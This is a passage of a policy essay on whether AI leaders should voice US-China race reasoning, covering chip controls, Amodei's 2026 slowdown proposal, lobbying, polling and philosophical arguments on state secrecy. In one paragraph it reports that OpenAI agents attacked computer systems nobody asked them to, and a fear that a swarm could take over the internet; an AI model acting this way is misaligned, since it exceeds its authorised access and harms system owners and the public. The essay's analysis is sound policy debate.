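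Chinese leaders have also had American actions to respond to. On 2 December 2024 the United States tightened its chip controls, and the next day China responded by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. The chip fund's money also went into what America had restricted, and Liang's complaint was about the restriction too.

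### Separating talk from action

Dates alone can mislead. The commission published its report on 19 November 2024, and DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model the next day. The report can't have caused the model, which would have taken more than a day to build. Any effect the report had on China over the next few months is hard to separate from the effects of the December chip controls, the success of R1 and the January 2025 announcement of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres.

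It helps to ask what each explanation predicts about the form of China's response as well as its date.

| If China responds mainly to | One would expect | The record so far |
|---|---|---|
| What Americans say | A change after major statements even when policy stays the same, and Chinese officials who mention the statements | Alibaba began talking about superintelligence in 2025, but much else had changed by then |
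| Export controls | Money for domestic chips, and retaliation soon after new rules | A large chip fund, and a mineral ban within a day |
| American models | Work on whatever a new model has just proved possible | R1 appeared four months after OpenAI's o1 |
| Its own plans | Steady progress along a path set earlier | AI Plus continues the emphasis on use in the 2017 plan |

The most informative episodes are those in which American talk was hostile but American action was conciliatory, or the reverse. In July 2025, for example, the Trump administration made a concession by letting Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with export controls. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that America wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack", an explanation that was insulting and apparently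 sincere. The Financial Times reported that August that senior Chinese officials had taken offence at the remarks and that regulators had begun discouraging companies from buying the chip.

Here a candid statement of motive seems to have changed a rival's behaviour when the action alone should have pushed it the other way. Chinese regulators also cited security flaws in the chip, and they already wanted companies to buy from Chinese makers such as Huawei, so Lutnick may only have strengthened an existing case. His motive was to keep China dependent, which is not quite race reasoning. Even so, the episode is better evidence for the third premise than anything that followed the commission's report. It also suggests that the harm comes from telling a rival which of its own actions would help America win. Chinese leaders had heard for years that America wanted to win, but Lutnick told them that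 buying American chips would help it do so.

Historians may eventually find far better evidence than any comparison of dates. If Chinese archives open as some Soviet ones did, they may contain a budget request that quotes an American speech, which would suggest that the speech influenced the request. A request drafted before the speech would be evidence against that influence.

### The September 2026 offer

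So far the American statements have been about winning. But on 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei combined race reasoning with an offer of restraint. He wrote that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

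Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever other companies did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

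Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, summarizes Amodei's views on four possible agreements with Beijing. Amodei thought a ban on using AI for biological weapons was feasible, but that testing models before release through a world standards body would be hard to enforce. He considered a speed limit on AI that improves AI "just on the edge of possible," in Parekh's words, and a full pause unlikely any time soon.

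Amodei also argued in the essay that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed, because a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei predicts that whoever gained such a lead could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. To protect the American lead, he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

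Other American AI companies responded favorably. Within hours, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he agreed and promised "we will do the same" on independent evaluators (Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, had argued against slowing down.

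The promise on evaluators is worth more than the expressions of agreement, because outsiders can check whether the evaluators have arrived. Musk gave up nothing by offering three words of agreement, a point Grech (2026) makes in the subtitle of *Dario Is Right*. Grech adds that neither Musk nor Altman had publicly defended the idea in the days after Trump attacked it.

Trump attacked it almost immediately. He said slowing down would give China an advantage and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the concern. By 14 September he was calling the idea a "sick conspiracy" and saying the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

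Beijing was also hostile to the Anthropic CEO's essay. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said that all parties should work together. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that was "packed with containment provisions targeting China". Trump and Xi were due to meet on 24 September with AI on the agenda, so both governments also had reasons to bargain in public.

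Neither Chinese response announced a faster programme or a cut in safety work. The visible damage from Amodei's candour in those two days was to the credibility of his offer. A reader in Beijing could take the safety proposals as a cover for the chip controls, as the *Global Times* did.

A change in American tone might not be enough if China expects an agreement to leave it permanently behind. In the assurance game described earlier, mutual restraint is worth 4 to each country and racing alone is worth 3. Suppose China's expectation reduces the value it places on mutual restraint from 4 to v. If v is less than 3, China will race even if it is certain that America will hold back.

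Amodei could answer that the chip controls would stay in place whether or not China agreed, and that they make racing less attractive by making it harder to win. That is a fair point, and the effect would lower the 3 as well as v. But if the controls stay either way, China would get only American restraint in return for its own, and Amodei had limited that restraint to the size of the American lead. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, raised this difficulty with Castillo and Chan. If the United States restricts China's access to computing power while asking for its help on safety, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

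Bauschard worries about a worse reaction. He writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to Beijing like "a closing window", and he cites a 2025 report in which analysts considered whether China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the lead became permanent. China would be reacting to the lead itself, but a leader who publicly promised to make the lead as large as possible could prompt China to act sooner, by making people think about a deadline they had not considered.

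Anthropic's own position made the offer less convincing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when it asked everyone to slow down. A leader gains from an agreement that keeps every company in its current position, but it also gives up the most if it slows down alone, and in November Anthropic did delay its next model by about six weeks. The same month, Amodei published proposals for legislation and a list of steps Anthropic had already taken voluntarily.

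Amodei combined candour about the race with an offer that different audiences understood differently. The leaders of competing American laboratories welcomed the proposal, which would bind them all equally. To the Chinese government, it was a proposal to bind China while keeping it behind. The episode doesn't show how Beijing would have responded to the same race reasoning attached to an equal bargain, because Amodei didn't offer one. IFP, a Washington think tank, has since suggested something closer to an equal bargain. It recommends that the American government use its existing AI talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them.

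### What rival laboratories did

A rival's influence is easier to trace in laboratories than in governments, because laboratories often copy something specific. Arbel and Tokson give several examples. In 2017 Google published the design of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. After DeepSeek released R1, Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had done it. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models, so that they could train their own models on the answers. In each case the rival was responding to a method or a product, and didn't need to know why the other company was racing.

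OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is the clearest case of a laboratory reacting to news alone. OpenAI says the work followed rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. On 8 September 2026 it published a solution that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. Live Science reported that month that credit for the solution is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

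OpenAI had some reason to say it started from a rumour that a solution existed, since that sounds more innocent than having seen somebody's method. But it had little reason to invent the rumour, because admitting to it also meant admitting that someone else was ahead. The account is therefore fairly good evidence that news of a rival's progress can redirect a laboratory within days. It doesn't show that OpenAI as a whole moved faster. OpenAI may have taken the agents off other work, and a week on fluid flow takes time away from building a stronger model.

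Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is harder to interpret. Ding's model of safety warnings is not evidence about what OpenAI did. Altman's remark about "fear-based marketing" shows that OpenAI was paying attention, but not whether he believed the warning. A chief executive frightened by a competitor's model might well say the same thing in public.

OpenAI's later releases also don't show whether Mythos made the company hurry. The leading laboratories release models so often that one is likely to appear within weeks of any announcement, and a model released in May was probably in training before April. Release dates that summer also partly reflected what the government would allow. In June it made Anthropic withdraw its best models for about three weeks and restricted OpenAI's as well, according to Parekh. To learn whether Mythos sped up OpenAI's work, someone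 would need the company's training plans and safety-testing schedules from before and after the announcement. OpenAI's staff could easily answer the question, and evaluators with employee-like access might be able to as well.

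## How race talk works on the speaker's own public and government

American leaders address most of their race talk to other Americans. An executive who warns a Senate committee about China usually wants something from the committee, such as lighter regulation or more funding. If the committee agrees, American companies may speed up, and China may react to the speedup even if nobody in Beijing read the testimony. Race talk could therefore intensify the race without telling China anything, in which case the first two premises of the case for silence would hardly matter.

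This domestic route has four links:

1. Someone uses the race as a reason for a policy.
2. Officials adopt the policy for that reason, and would not have adopted it otherwise.
3. Developers move faster or take less care as a result.
4. The rival reacts to what the developers or the government did.

Rivals clearly react to each other's actions. China banned mineral exports a day after new American chip controls, and Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes the controls and China's response as a "snowball effect". It is also easy to show that people cite the race when they ask for things. It is harder to show whether officials act because of that argument, and whether developers then behave differently.

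### What companies asked for and what they got

In March 2025 AI companies sent the White House suggestions for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by the AI policy publication Transformer. OpenAI gave beating China as its reason for building data centres faster, getting the government to use more AI and loosening copyright limits on training data. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) found similar language in other submissions. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on advanced models, and Anthropic warned that American developers might have to move overseas if they couldn't get enough energy.

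The July plan did call for faster construction, more government purchases of AI and less state regulation. But Trump had ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" before the companies replied, so they were partly repeating the government's own argument.

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done, but the record on particular bills is more mixed. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, paid for a website with the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated objection was that it selected models by size and cost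 instead of by the risk of their uses. The China argument may have helped build opposition to the bill even if it didn't persuade Newsom.

In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation argued that the United States would lose the race to China without it. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May as part of a budget bill. State officials from both parties objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Evidently, some senators who agreed that America must stay ahead of China did not think this required blocking state regulation.

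The argument's clearest success came on 21 May 2026, when the White House called off the signing of an executive order about three hours before the ceremony. The order would have created a system for companies to voluntarily submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. Lawfare reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning with concerns from the industry. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg and Musk had also spoken to Trump since the previous evening. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

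Even here the cause is uncertain. Some of Nextgov's sources for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives could not attend the signing. PYMNTS reports that Musk denied pressing Trump to drop the order. The industry was also divided, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both supported the vetting system, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). The victory was partial, because in June Trump issued an order that called for voluntary access up to 30 days before release. If the race argument caused the change, it removed at most two months of testing from a voluntary system.

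The evidence that race talk increases government spending is weaker. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's annual request for AI spending rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while two companies that stressed the Chinese threat, Palantir and Scale AI, won large contracts. But Scale won its $249 million contract in 2022, the year before its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, gave his well-known warning about Chinese spending to a House subcommittee. The amounts are also small compared with private investment, so a larger Pentagon budget probably had little effect on the pace of the leading laboratories.

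Sometimes the race argument comes after the decision it is meant to justify. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day DeepSeek released R1. Sacks then said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order. That may have been a good argument for the decision, but R1 can't have been Trump's reason for making it.

Public silence would not prevent these domestic effects, because much race talk happens in private conversations. One official told Lawfare that Sacks made his call "unbeknownst to anybody". According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". An executive who followed the advice to keep race reasoning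 from the public could still have made both approaches, and critics would have had less chance to answer them.

### Sincere advocates

The companies' conclusions fit their business interests suspiciously well. Nvidia sells chips and thinks America wins by selling them widely, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, thinks America should withhold them from China. At a September 2025 conference covered in Axios's *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Amodei said that selling the chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls but saw an opportunity in spreading American technology abroad. They share the premise that "we must beat China", but it does not settle what to do.

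AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* traces the pattern back to the mid-2010s and says that industry-motivated actors have used arms-race talk the most, mainly to resist regulation. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony on a Facebook user-data scandal included the argument that breaking up the company would strengthen Chinese companies. Rendall and colleagues compare today's lobbying to past cases in which groups exaggerated foreign threats when they had privileged information and something to gain.

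A financial interest doesn't prove someone is insincere, though. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund after publishing his essay on the race, and it now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres. He profits if others believe him, but he would also lose money if he were wrong, and someone who only pretended to believe his argument would have less reason to take that risk.

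Transformer accepts that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". It discloses its own connections to the dispute. Its article draws on a paper by the article's author, its editor, Ó hÉigeartaigh and another researcher. Transformer's main funder, formerly named Open Philanthropy, also supported research institutes that seem to have influenced Biden's China policy.

Sincere race reasoning can intensify a race through policy at least as much as slogans can. The officials behind the chip controls of October 2022 are probably the best example of such reasoning. Several of them came from research institutes, and one had studied threats to human survival. They feared that whichever country reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance. They were not asking for contracts, and the controls cost American chipmakers sales. Yet their policy, more than any advertisement or lobbying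 campaign, gave China something to retaliate against.

The danger these officials had in mind is also real. A government with much better AI could use it for cyberattacks, weapons or surveillance, and a badly designed rule could delay the developers best placed to respond. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts that AI raises security problems but objects to what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to win the race. This belief makes sense only if a lead lasts, if rules slow developers substantially and if the extra speed improves security more than the lost oversight would have. Abiri rejects all three assumptions, and against the first he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months.

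His second objection also applies to the domestic route to a faster race. If well-designed rules barely slow developers, abolishing them will not speed developers up much. But much of his evidence comes from environmental regulation, and car makers had decades to adapt to emissions standards. A laboratory that expects the next six months to be decisive might consider even a 90-day review a serious delay. Loosening rules could also make developers less careful without making them faster, which would still intensify the race.

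### An experiment with race messages

Race talk may also work on officials indirectly, by persuading the voters they answer to. GovAI tested this in a survey of 2,000 Americans that it published in January 2019, long before most people had used a chatbot. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the experiment. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more, and each of the others read one of three additional messages:

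- The nationalist message was that the United States should invest much more to stay ahead. It quoted a leaked memo by a senior national security official, who wrote that China had its own "21st Century Manhattan Project".
- The war-risk message was that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not control. It quoted Elon Musk's warning about a third world war.
- The common-humanity message contained the same warning about military AI, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of the world.

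Participants then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. The percentages below come from GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*.

| Message | Agree with investing more | Disagree with investing more | Agree with cooperating |
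|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% |

The nationalist message had no detectable effect on either answer. Only the war-risk message did, lowering support for military investment. The share who agreed fell by about three percentage points. GovAI reports a 27 per cent reduction, but this seems to refer to the average score on a scale from −2 to 2. That average was only about 0.6 in the control group, so a small drop is a large percentage. GovAI's *Executive summary* calls the effect a slight decrease.

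There is also some reason to doubt that the effect was real. The common-humanity group read the same warning about uncontrollable weapons, and its support for investment did not fall. GovAI also made six comparisons, testing three messages on two questions. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 per cent test by luck.

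The nationalist message's failure doesn't show that race talk has no effect on the public, because the control group had also just read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment measured only the effect of an extra paragraph, and years of speeches might have a larger one.

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, found a bigger shift with a simpler method. It asked Americans whether they wanted limits on rapid AI development, raised the possibility of China becoming the world leader, and asked again. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 per cent, though 50 per cent still wanted limits. Without a control group, it is hard to know how many people changed their minds and how many gave the answer the question suggested.

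### What Americans wanted in 2026

Recent polls seem to contradict each other. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the United States to be "the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence". *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 per cent said it was extremely or very important, and 22 per cent said it was not too important or not at all important. Among Republicans, 54 per cent chose one of the top two answers, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats.

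Two months earlier, the polling firm Change Research had surveyed 2,702 registered voters. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority wanted the government to regulate AI more strictly, even if that meant "potentially ceding the lead" to China.

The simplest explanation is that the surveys asked different questions. Pew asked how much people valued leadership, without mentioning a trade-off, while Change Research made them choose between leadership and safety. People can want both and still prefer one when they have to choose. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports this pattern in a 2025 Gallup survey, in which 79 per cent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80 per cent wanted the government to keep safety rules even if development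 slowed. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which promotes American competitiveness in AI, co-sponsored the survey, so the support for rules is unlikely to reflect a sponsor's bias against racing.

Pollsters also create differences by choosing different cutoffs. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) answers "resounding yes" to whether the public sees AI as a contest the country must win, because 72 per cent rated American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) shows that Pew's much lower figure of 43 per cent excludes another 34 per cent who called leadership "somewhat important". Including them brings the total to 77 per cent, close to RAND's figure and Gallup's.

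The wording of the trade-off matters too. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was limited regulation of companies or strict regulations "that might allow countries like China to become the world leader". Limited regulation worried 43 per cent more, strict regulations worried 33 per cent more, and nearly a quarter weren't sure. The safety concern was still more common but fell short of a majority, perhaps because people who fear both dangers find it hard to say which is bigger.

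### When the audience rejects the argument

If most voters prefer safety even after pollsters mention China, a leader who openly gives the race as a reason for taking a risk might lose the argument. Opponents could dispute the estimate of China's position, ask how large the risk is or propose a safer way to stay ahead. A leader who gives no reason avoids these challenges. Candid disclosure could therefore slow the race by provoking opposition from the domestic audience that slogans are supposed to win over.

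Most of the evidence about lobbying concerns slogans, so it reveals little about the effects of candid disclosure. In January 2025 Sacks defended removing rules by saying that the race was very competitive. In May 2026 Trump postponed a new order, saying that America was ahead of everybody. If a narrow lead and a wide one are both treated as reasons against oversight, the size of the lead does not determine the conclusion, and correcting the estimate would not change it. A candid speaker would have to say how large a lead would be enough to allow a safety review, and voters could then hold the speaker to that answer.

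The public could use an honest estimate of which country leads in AI. In Pew's June survey, 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12 per cent thought the United States was, although the strongest public models are American. People who wrongly believe their country is behind may accept risks they would otherwise refuse. But an honest leader might have to report that the country's lead was disappearing, which could well increase support for racing.

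A candid account from someone who races despite believing that AI is dangerous would also mention the danger, which slogans about the rival leave out. The war-risk message in GovAI's experiment resembled such a warning, and it was the only message that reduced support for military investment. The effect was too small and uncertain to be strong evidence, but it was in the direction that advocates of candour would expect.

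An audience that rejects the race argument would probably demand safeguards before a halt. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by a group that campaigns for regulation, found that they preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 to 8 per cent, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* tested replies to the argument that America should build more data centres to boost its economy and keep up with China. A call to protect consumers and the environment while building had a net score of +44, compared with +4 for a call to slow or stop construction. Open debate may therefore increase developers' caution more than it reduces their speed.

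It may not even do that if voters care more about other issues. Agreeing with a pollster takes no effort, while the industry spends heavily on elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a campaign fund in August 2025 that raised over $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The defeat of the ban on state regulation shows that opponents can still win when the proposal is public and they have time to organize, but they had no such chance on the morning Sacks phoned the president.

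Public argument, unlike private lobbying, also lets the rival hear the objections to racing as well as the case for it. A frightened Chinese government that watched American legislators reject a race policy would have some reason to think the United States might hold back. An ambitious government might take the same vote as a sign of weakness, but it would learn at least as much from watching America slow down.

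## Second-order publicity as a middle course

If the first four premises hold, a leader who openly says "we race because they will" makes the rival speed up. The case for silence also depends on a fifth premise, that this harm outweighs what the public loses by not hearing the reason. This premise looks strongest when a leader has to choose between saying everything and saying nothing.

Leaders can also disclose some things and hide others. Suppose, using invented figures, that full disclosure would raise the chance that the rival speeds up by 20 percentage points, 15 from estimates and dates and 5 from the motive. A leader who hides only the estimates and dates avoids the 15-point increase. Hiding the motive as well avoids the other 5, but then the public can't judge the reason for the risk it is running. Nobody knows the real figures, but the motive's share is probably small in the American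 case, because China had already learned most of the motive from the chip controls of 2022.

Dennis Thompson proposed a general rule about which parts of a policy a democracy may hide. His rule is part of a much older debate about plans that would fail if announced.

### Plans that fail when announced

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a test for political plans. An action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the general rule the actor is following, is incompatible with publicity. Passing the test doesn't prove that a plan is right.

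In one example, Kant asks whether a large state may absorb a small one that splits its territory, if the large state needs continuous territory to preserve itself. He answers that the large state could never announce such a rule, because small states would unite against it in advance or other powers would compete to take the small one. He takes this as a sign that the plan is unjust.

Race reasoning is similar, because the large state also says that it must act to preserve itself, and its neighbours would also take precautions if they heard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Kant's example makes the test too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. The police raid on the mafia fails the test even though it is just. A state so strong that nobody dares to oppose it would pass, because it could announce the annexation and carry it out anyway. Kant himself says that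 a ruler with irresistible power can safely publish a threat to punish rebellion with death.

Used this way, the test partly measures power. A country with an unbeatable lead in AI could announce that it meant to dominate everyone else, while a country struggling to avoid being dominated might have to keep its plans secret. It would be odd to conclude that only the second country was doing wrong.

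Whether a plan passes the test also depends on how generally someone states it. "We will raid the warehouse on Tuesday" fails, but "the police may raid criminals without warning" passes. Similarly, a government could hardly announce that it will train a model in March and skip two months of testing because a Chinese laboratory is ten weeks behind. But it could easily announce that it will take some risks with AI to stop a rival from gaining a dangerous lead, and American officials have said roughly that for two years.

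Almost anything can pass a test of second-order publicity if the public statement is general enough. The encyclopedia describes hypothetical courts that aim at peace but let people believe they aim at justice, because people accept rulings more readily when they think them just. The courts would lose this benefit if they announced the practice, but they could still announce that officials may sometimes let people mistake one legitimate aim for another. A leader could hide race reasoning behind talk of jobs or medical research in the same way.

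### Whose resistance counts

In 1996 the philosopher David Luban suggested a way to distinguish the raid from the annexation. If an announcement would defeat a plan, that counts against the plan only when the resistance rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. It therefore counts against annexing small states, which have every right to avoid annexation, but not against raiding mafiosi, who have no right to avoid arrest.

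To apply this to "we race because they will", we need to know who would resist and why. A rival government might speed up because it fears that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else. If the speaker wants lasting dominance, the rival is in the position of Kant's small states, and its resistance counts against the plan. If the speaker only wants to avoid being dominated, the rival has much less reason to object, though it may not be able to tell which the speaker wants. A rival that speeds up because it wants dominance for itself has no more reason to object than the mafiosi do.

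How a rival resists also matters, because a country's right to protect itself doesn't include a right to endanger everyone else by abandoning safety tests. So even a rival with a legitimate fear could respond in a way that shouldn't count against the original plan.

The answer is clearer for the leader's own public. A leader who hides race reasoning really out of worry that voters will refuse to accept the danger fails Luban's version of the test, whatever the rival would have done. The voters' refusal would defeat the plan, and it would be justified because people may decline a risk that someone else wants to impose on them.

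Silence keeps a leader's reason from both the voters and the rival, so a leader who is avoiding the voters can always claim to be worried about the rival. One way to test that claim is to ask the leader to explain the decision in confidence to someone who could object on the public's behalf, such as a senior member of the opposition. The rival wouldn't hear the explanation, so fear of alarming it would be a much weaker reason to refuse, and a leader who still refused would probably be trying to avoid the objection.

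### Sidgwick's secret exceptions

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that an action can be right if done in secret even though it would be wrong if done openly. He was a utilitarian, so he judged actions by how much happiness they produce.

Sidgwick's reason was that exceptions to a moral rule can spread once they are publicly allowed. He contrasted lying with staying single. It would be a disaster if everyone stayed single, but society can safely permit it because most people want to marry anyway. If society permitted lying whenever it does more good than harm, the feeling against lying would weaken and people would lie far more often. A utilitarian who finds a justified exception should therefore use it quietly. Sidgwick added that the opinion that secrecy can make an action right should itself "be kept comparatively secret". Luban calls this view "conspiratorial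 utilitarianism".

Advocates of silence about race reasoning have two reasons to keep their advice secret as well. The first is that the advice loses force once rivals know about it. The second, which is Sidgwick's, is that if every official knew that a listening rival was a good enough excuse for hiding a motive, many would use that excuse when it didn't apply.

But if the advice stays secret, the public can't object to it, limit it or find out who is using it. Sidgwick trusted an enlightened few to use their exceptions well. Here the few would be officials and executives already committed to racing, who would decide whether others should hear the argument against them.

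### What Thompson would allow

Thompson would let a government keep secrets but not conceal that it keeps them. Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, called for "second order publicity about first order secrecy". He and the political theorist Amy Gutmann had already set out conditions for acceptable secrecy in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), which Rahul Sagar quotes in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*:

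- The government may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself.
- Citizens know that the government is hiding those details.
- Citizens can decide in advance whether the policy is justified, and can review the details after officials have carried it out.

Unmarked police cars are a familiar example of second-order publicity. Voters can argue about whether the police should use them, and can forbid them, without learning which cars are unmarked. Speeding drivers learn from the debate that such cars exist, but this doesn't help them much.

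Gutmann and Thompson distinguish particular secrets, which protect things like an identifiable source or target, from general secrets, which hide a government's larger plans and goals. The conditions permit only the first kind. They also describe "secrecy in the service of deliberation", where officials meet in private because they will argue more freely.

In a harsher example from Sagar, a government that wanted secret prisons would need the public's approval to have them but wouldn't have to discuss any particular prison. As the example suggests, these are conditions for authorizing secrecy, and they don't prevent a public from authorizing something terrible.

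*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010), a legal scholar's study of government secrets, divides the arrangement into three stages. At Time One, the public decides how much openness to give up and on what subjects. At Time Two, officials act, and the public may not know whether it approves. At Time Three, the public finds out and judges. Race reasoning strains all three stages, because a leader who invokes it usually wants to act before there is time for debate and expects the result to be permanent.

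Thompson's rule excludes deep secrets, whose existence is unknown to the people they are kept from. The public first learned in late 2005 that the CIA was running secret prisons, perhaps four years after the agency had set them up. As Sagar describes the rule, it would have allowed the government to hide where the prisons were. But the government also hid the decision to have them, so voters had nothing to approve or reject.

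Pozen argues that a vote can't make deep secrets legitimate, because people can't meaningfully consent to actions they won't understand at all. He compares such a vote to voting away the right to vote. He also treats depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know a secret exists, what kinds of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. A secret becomes less deep when officials with different jobs and loyalties learn of it, even if the public doesn't.

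American agencies sometimes answer a request for a document by refusing to confirm or deny that it exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response. The agency conceals even whether it is keeping a secret, which seems to break Thompson's second condition. But the public can know and debate the rule that permits such answers, whereas Sidgwick would have kept the rule itself secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the practice can be acceptable if the public does debate the rule and someone checks how agencies use it.

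A government could therefore decline to say whether it has a report on one foreign laboratory, as long as everyone knows that it collects such reports and may decline to discuss them. It could not give the same answer when citizens ask whether it is racing.

### Is the reason for racing a detail?

Thompson's rule allows details to be kept secret, but race reasoning doesn't seem to be a detail. Suppose a government shortens the safety tests for a new model because it thinks a rival is about to overtake it. Its policy is to accept more danger in exchange for speed. Its belief about the rival is the reason for that policy, and citizens would have to assess that reason to "decide in advance" whether the policy is justified. If the government said only "we are shortening the tests", it would be asking people to approve the policy without giving them any argument for it.

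Other writers also include reasons in what should be public. Pozen recommends that Congress require the executive to disclose the types of action it has taken, its reasons, and the procedures and legal authority it acted under, while letting it keep the specifics secret. The book *Secret Government* describes an understanding of publicity that forbids officials to hide their reasons for policy choices.

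A defender of silence could reply by describing the policy more broadly. If the policy is "to protect the country's position in important technologies", then shortening one set of tests is a detail, and so is the reason for doing it. But this raises the problem of generality again, because officials could make almost any reason count as a detail by describing the policy vaguely enough.

One way to tell whether a hidden fact is a detail is to ask whether learning it might change a reasonable citizen's mind about the policy. Someone who supports shorter tests would probably still support them after learning that the work will begin on 3 March and not 10 March, so the date is a detail. The motive is more than a detail, because a supporter who had assumed that the tests were useless might well change their mind on learning that they were being shortened because of China.

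The estimate of the rival's position is a harder case. Citizens need it to judge the motive, so it is part of the justification too. But it may depend on spies, and news that a contest is close can make both sides less careful. Thompson's rule gives no clear answer, which fits Chinen's wider complaint that democratic principles raise the right questions about secrecy but offer only rough guidance on the answers.

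### Dividing up race reasoning

Even so, a government could follow the spirit of the rule by treating the parts of its reasoning differently.

| | What the public hears at the start | What stays secret for a time | When that comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | That rivalry is a reason for taking the risk, and what the leader fears the rival would do | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Conditions for stopping | What the rival would have to do, and what danger would make the speaker stop alone | Methods for catching a cheat | When they no longer help anyone to cheat |
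| Estimate of the rival | That an estimate exists, and whether independent reviewers think it supports the policy | The estimate and its sources | On a fixed date, unless the reviewers postpone it |
| Timetable | That a risky decision is coming, and who will review it | Dates and the scale of the work | When the work is finished, or at once if it stops |

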